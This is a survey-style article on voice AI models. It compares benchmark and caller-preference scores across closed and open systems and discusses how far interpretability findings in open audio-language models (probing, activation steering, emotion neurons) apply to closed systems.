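Among closed systems, the closest available comparison of sizes is between the Mini models and the standard versions, which are presumably larger. Each Mini model's task completion rate was about 15 percentage points lower than its standard counterpart's. On Full Duplex Bench, one Mini model scored 2 points higher than its counterpart and the other scored 4 points lower. Size seems to affect task completion but has very little effect on timing, perhaps partly because OpenAI's Realtime service uses voice activity detection, which checks whether someone is speaking, to help manage turns.

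Reasoning made an even bigger difference than size. Gemini 3.8 Live completed more than twice as many tasks with extended thinking, though its timing got slightly worse. Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind τ-Voice, also credits reasoning for most of the recent progress. The best score rose from 30% for OpenAI's August 2025 model to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026, according to *𝜏-voice*, Sierra's later account of the benchmark.

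GPT-Live-1's score measures the voice model and its backend together. Changing the backend from Sol to Astra, with more reasoning, raised the score by 15 points with the same voice model. Artificial Analysis says that GPT-Live-1 gets a different setting for the simulated caller and the extra instructions to delegate. The leaderboard already listed 74.5% on 16 November, based on a single trial, but didn't mention the setting or the instructions, so they may not have applied to that run.

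That uncertainty comes from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis now also runs τ-Voice 2.0, which has 50 tasks in each of three areas, a caller played by GPT-5.5 and only two voices, and it warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable. By 26 November, its chart was headed "τ-Voice 2.0", but the scores in the accompanying table hadn't changed. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, scored 39.8% when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its voice index in June, and it had the same score on 16 and 26 November. A different test is unlikely to reproduce every score to the decimal point, so the older entries are almost certainly from version 1.0 and comparable with those from June. Phonic 1.1 appeared only after 16 November, so its 82.8% could come from either version and can't be reliably compared with Phonic 1's score.

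Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. Artificial Analysis scores Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at 52.1%, 15 points lower than Sierra does. That difference is as large as the gap between OpenAI's standard and Mini models.

None of the open full-duplex models in the first table has a τ-Voice score. That doesn't mean they would all fail the test, but at least PersonaPlex wasn't ready for it, since Roy and colleagues list connecting the model to external tools as future work. A model that solves 19% of short reasoning puzzles would also probably struggle to apply an airline's refund rules.

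An open voice model could delegate such work to a large text model, as GPT-Live-1 does. Some evidence for this approach comes from *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which found that cascades of a speech recogniser and a text model did better on tool-using tasks than models that process speech directly. Testing PersonaPlex with a strong open backend would show how much of the gap comes from the voice model.

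### What callers prefer

The Speech Agent Arena, also run by Artificial Analysis, uses real callers. Each participant gets one of 35 scenarios, such as booking a dental check-up or asking about a swimming pool's opening hours, and completes it with two systems without knowing which they are. They must then choose the system they preferred. In the 15 scenarios that require tools, judge models check whether the system took the right final action. Preference scores are on an Elo scale, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1000.

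| System | Preference | Task success | Full Duplex Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 1092 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1083 | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1053 | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 1013 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 908 | 89.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 816 | 77.8% | 98.4% |

The most preferred system in the table has the worst timing, and the least preferred has the best. By the usual Elo formula, callers would choose Gemini 3.1 Flash Live over Qwen Audio about 83% of the time, although Qwen completed slightly more tasks. They may care more about the voice, wording or accent than about the timing errors that Full Duplex Bench counts. PersonaPlex's 91.0% is therefore a poor guide to whether people would enjoy talking to it, and the Arena has no votes on any open full-duplex model.

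On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* in September 2026, ElevenLabs' standard cascade had a task success rate of 90.5%, above the 85.1% of OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime-1.5. Inworld's cascade scored 69.9% with the same text model as ElevenLabs' cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two companies use different recognisers, synthesisers and connecting software, and register tools differently, so some combination of these accounts for the gap of about 20 points between their cascades.

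## Whether findings inside open models would hold for closed ones

Benchmarks can compare open and closed systems because both produce answers. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, also requires access to those computations. Suppose a voice assistant on a hospital phone line keeps missing the panic in callers' voices. Its encoder may discard the signs of panic, in which case the assistant needs a better encoder. Or the backbone may receive those signs but respond only to the words, in which case it needs different training. The replies could look the same either way. To tell which is happening, a researcher has to record the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes as it processes the call), then change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

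Outside researchers can't examine the internals of a closed system, so they use open models as stand-ins. How far their conclusions apply to closed systems depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Test in an open model | What a closed system's answers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A certain layer distinguishes whispering from ordinary speech | Train a simple classifier on that layer's activations | Whether the information gets through, but not which layer holds it |
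| Cause | Certain neurons make the model answer "angry" | Switch them off and compare the answers | Nothing direct |
| Behaviour | The model judges emotion mostly from the words | Keep the words the same and change the voice | The behaviour itself |

An assistant's answers can sometimes show whether information from the audio is present in the model. If it reliably responds differently when only the voice changes, information about the voice must have reached its output. An unchanged response is inconclusive, because the information may have been lost during processing or may not have been used.

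### Different internals at the same size

Two models can differ a lot internally even if they have the same size, encoder and backbone. Hsu and colleagues trained three extra 2-billion-parameter models to compare ConvexLLM's C-GATE interface with an MLP and a Q-Former. They gave each model 200 questions in speech and in text, and compared its vectors for the two versions of each question after every layer of the backbone. They subtracted the average vector of the other questions to remove what all the questions had in common, then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

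By block 7, the similarity was 0.69 with C-GATE, 0.45 with the MLP and 0.44 with the Q-Former. The MLP model came close to C-GATE's level only at the final block, with 0.67, and the Q-Former model never got above 0.63. The vectors differed even more in length. Text embeddings in this backbone average 0.65, while the MLP's vectors averaged 36.7 and the Q-Former's 25.2. C-GATE can't produce such long vectors because its output is a weighted average of text embeddings.

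A researcher who studied only the C-GATE model might conclude that spoken and written questions look much alike by block 7, but they look much less alike in the other two models. Hsu and colleagues trained only one model per interface, but chance is unlikely to explain a more than 50-fold difference in vector length. These differences may not affect behaviour much, since longer-trained models with the C-GATE and MLP interfaces scored within 2 points of each other on VoiceBench.

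Some findings may not apply to models with a different design. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examines Google's Gemma 4 12B, an open model without a dedicated speech encoder. A claim about what the last layers of an encoder contain can't apply to that model. Outsiders generally don't know whether a closed voice model has a separate encoder.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

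*Heard but Not Heeded* tests whether information about speaking style is present inside four open models: Whisper, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Chroma-4B, a spoken dialogue model that can clone voices. The recordings contain the same sentences spoken in seven styles. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the style from each layer's activations, then tested it on a speaker whose recordings weren't used to train it.

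The probe's accuracy peaked at 82–85% in the last third of each encoder and was still 79–81% after the interface in the two Qwen models. Yet the three models other than Whisper named the style correctly only 20–54% of the time.

The probe results didn't predict which model would do best. In the last layer of the backbone, the probe was right 79% of the time for Qwen2-Audio and 74% for Qwen2.5-Omni. But Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispered clips, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio.

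The team also measured how far each model's answers depended on the words:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\hat{t}, x)}{I(\hat{t}, x) + I(\hat{t}, e)}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the tone the model names, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the speaking style. $I$ is normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Leakage is near 1 when the model's answers depend on the words and near 0 when they depend on the voice. It was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. There are many more sentences than styles, which raises the measure for every model, but the models' order stayed the same when the team grouped the sentences into seven clusters.

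The team attributes the difference between the Qwen models to training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Omni to generate speech as well as text, which rewards the model for keeping information about the voice. The two models have nearly identical encoders and are similar in size, so scale is an unlikely explanation. But their interfaces differ and their backbones have different numbers of layers, so comparing them can't show that learning to speak caused the difference. If it did, a closed speech-to-speech model such as GPT-Live-1 might behave more like Qwen2.5-Omni.

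### Changing activations to change the answer

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether such information affects a model's output by editing activations in four open models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4 Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. Their recordings had the same or nearly the same words, spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions.

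They first measured how much the recording helped each model compared with text:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{audio}} - r_{\text{text}}}{r_{\text{text+cue}} - r_{\text{text}}}$$

Each $r$ is recall, the share of clips of a given kind that the model labels correctly. Suppose a model identifies 20% of questions from a plain transcript, 80% from a transcript with a note about the intonation, and 40% from the recording. Its recovery is $(40-20)/(80-20)$, or about 33%.

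Peng and Nuchged examined 11 pairings of a model with a set of recordings. In seven of them, activations in the late layers distinguished the categories well, but recovery was only 0–59%, which they call underuse. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the cue was written out.

They then took the average activations for two categories at one late layer, such as angry and neutral speech, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations for a new clip:

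$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{angry}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}})$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, each $\mu$ is the average for one category, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit shifted the models' answers in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations of model, recordings and category pair. On one set of recordings, it raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled as angry from 37% to 100%.

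But strong edits also made models mislabel some clips from the opposite category. The experiment shows that these activations can control the answer, but it's weaker evidence that they do so without edits. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) reports that interventions in selected layers to strengthen the influence of the audio, compared with silence, raised accuracy on MMAU by up to 8 points without changing any weights.

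In Peng and Nuchged's study, three of the four models had encoders that are versions of Whisper or resemble it, and these encoders passed information about emotion on to the backbone. Phi-4's encoder has a different design and lost much of that information when the words were the same. Someone who had studied only the other three models would have looked for Phi-4's problem in the wrong place, and could make the same mistake with a closed system.

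### Neurons linked to particular emotions

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for much smaller components. They recorded how often each neuron in the backbone's feed-forward layers was active while the model correctly recognised an emotion. For each emotion, they selected 0.5% of the neurons and either switched them off or amplified them. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, when they selected neurons by how much more often they were active for one emotion than for any other.

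| Model | Neurons off, matching emotion | Neurons off, other emotions | Random neurons off | Neurons amplified, matching emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |

Switching off the neurons for anger, for example, should mainly harm recognition of anger, and this pattern appeared in all three models. But when Zhao and colleagues instead chose the neurons that were active most often for an emotion, switching them off lowered Audio Flamingo 3's scores by about 35 points both on that emotion and on others.

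Zhao and colleagues had to find a new set of neurons in each of the three models, so they showed that each model has such a set, not that the same neurons do the same job in all of them. These models are also similar. All have 28-layer backbones, and all were reportedly built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, so their agreement is weaker evidence about an unrelated closed system than agreement among three independently developed models would be.

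### Similar activations with different answers

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to see whether a model that represents spoken and written questions similarly also answers them equally well. It compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of activations matches the pattern in another.

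Representations of spoken and written questions became similar in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6. Qwen2-Audio had no such stage, and LLaMA-Omni was in between. Even so, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 12.8 points lower on spoken BBH puzzles than on written ones.

To find where the two versions diverged, Hsu, Tian and colleagues calculated a margin at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni:

$$m = p(\text{correct answer}) - p(\text{most likely wrong answer})$$

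The model solved 233 of 1,000 BBH puzzles only when they were written. On those, the average margin in the last six layers was 0.135 higher for the written version. On the 107 it solved only when they were spoken, the margin was 0.230 higher for the spoken version. Some difference was expected because the team grouped the puzzles by which version the model solved. The divergence is visible in the late layers, but this result doesn't explain it.

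They also tested for a cause by concentrating the model's attention on fewer parts of the speech in the same six layers. This made it favour one of two possible answers more strongly in all four versions of the experiment, whether or not that answer was correct. They did this only in Qwen2.5-Omni, so nobody knows whether the change would have the same effect in the other three models, let alone in a much larger one.

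### Whether mechanisms survive a change of size

No published study seems to follow a mechanism through several sizes of one complete speech model family. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) identified features in audio models that people could name and researchers could use to steer the output, but they leave larger models to future work, as do Hsu, Tian and colleagues.

The closest evidence comes from studies of speech encoders. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) found that probes decode speaker identity and emotion clearly better from larger encoders, but basic acoustic and prosodic features often only marginally better. *Objective Intelligibility Prediction Using Distance Metrics on Speech Foundation Model Representations* (2026) compares Whisper Tiny, Base and Large-v3, whose encoders have 4, 6 and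 32 layers. The layers that correlated most strongly with a recording's intelligibility were in corresponding positions in all three encoders. On one dataset, for example, the last layer was always the strongest. Large-v3 gave the strongest correlations, but OpenAI trained it on 5 million hours of audio and the smaller two on 680,000, so size may not be the reason.

For complete models, the best evidence comes from text models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studies circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) in Pythia text models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Models of very different sizes tended to use a similar algorithm, but larger models used more components. The algorithm also often stayed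 the same during training while individual components changed.

If speech models are similar, a general account such as "the backbone receives tone but underuses it" is more likely to carry over to a larger model than a claim about particular neurons. However, the largest of these text models is smaller than most open voice assistants, and none of them combines words with sound.

### A test that includes a closed system

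Researchers could test how far a finding carries over by checking it first in small open models and finally through a closed system's API. The underuse that Peng and Nuchged reported is a good candidate because their edits worked in four models.

1. Find the mechanism in several small models with different encoders and backbones, and confirm it by changing activations.
2. Write down in advance a prediction that needs only the model's answers. For underuse, it could be that recovery will be below 60% on recordings with matching words.
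3. Test both the prediction and the mechanism in the largest available open model. LongCat-Flash-Omni, with about 560 billion parameters, would be a demanding choice. Peng and Nuchged caution that some of their methods may not suit mixture-of-experts models, so researchers would probably have to adapt them.
4. Send the same recordings to the closed system and test only the prediction. Refusals should be counted separately, and delegation to a backend should be switched off where possible. The plain-transcript and written-cue conditions must use the same model and version as the recordings.

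A match in the last step would show that the closed system behaves as predicted on those recordings, but it would reveal much less about why. In Peng and Nuchged's data, recovery was below 60% in all seven combinations with underuse and also in three of the other four, where the information about emotion was already weak in the encoder or the backbone. If a closed system were equally likely to resemble any of the 11 combinations, a match would raise the probability of underuse from 64% (7 in 11) to 70% (7 in 10).

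A second task could distinguish the explanations better. Researchers could play two recordings of the same sentence, one angry and one neutral, and ask which speaker sounds angrier. A system that had lost the difference would have to guess. If the closed system usually chose correctly but still called both speakers neutral when asked about each one separately, it would be retaining the information but not using it to judge a single recording. Outsiders still wouldn't know which layer held the information, or whether editing activations would correct the answer.

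Hsu, Tian and colleagues' results suggest another prediction that researchers could test using only a closed model's answers. When the recordings were sped up by 20%, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 61 of the 178 puzzles that it had previously solved in writing but not from speech. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the change must also have caused new errors. A similar result in a closed system would suggest that it has a similar weakness with long recordings, but several mechanisms could produce that weakness.

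If the closed system had a recovery of 95%, the claim about behaviour would be wrong for that system. But its late layers might still represent tone much as the small models' do, and later training might have taught it to use that information. The most informative failure could come earlier, in the large open model. If that model behaved as predicted but editing its activations had no effect, the same behaviour in a closed system would be poor evidence of a shared mechanism.
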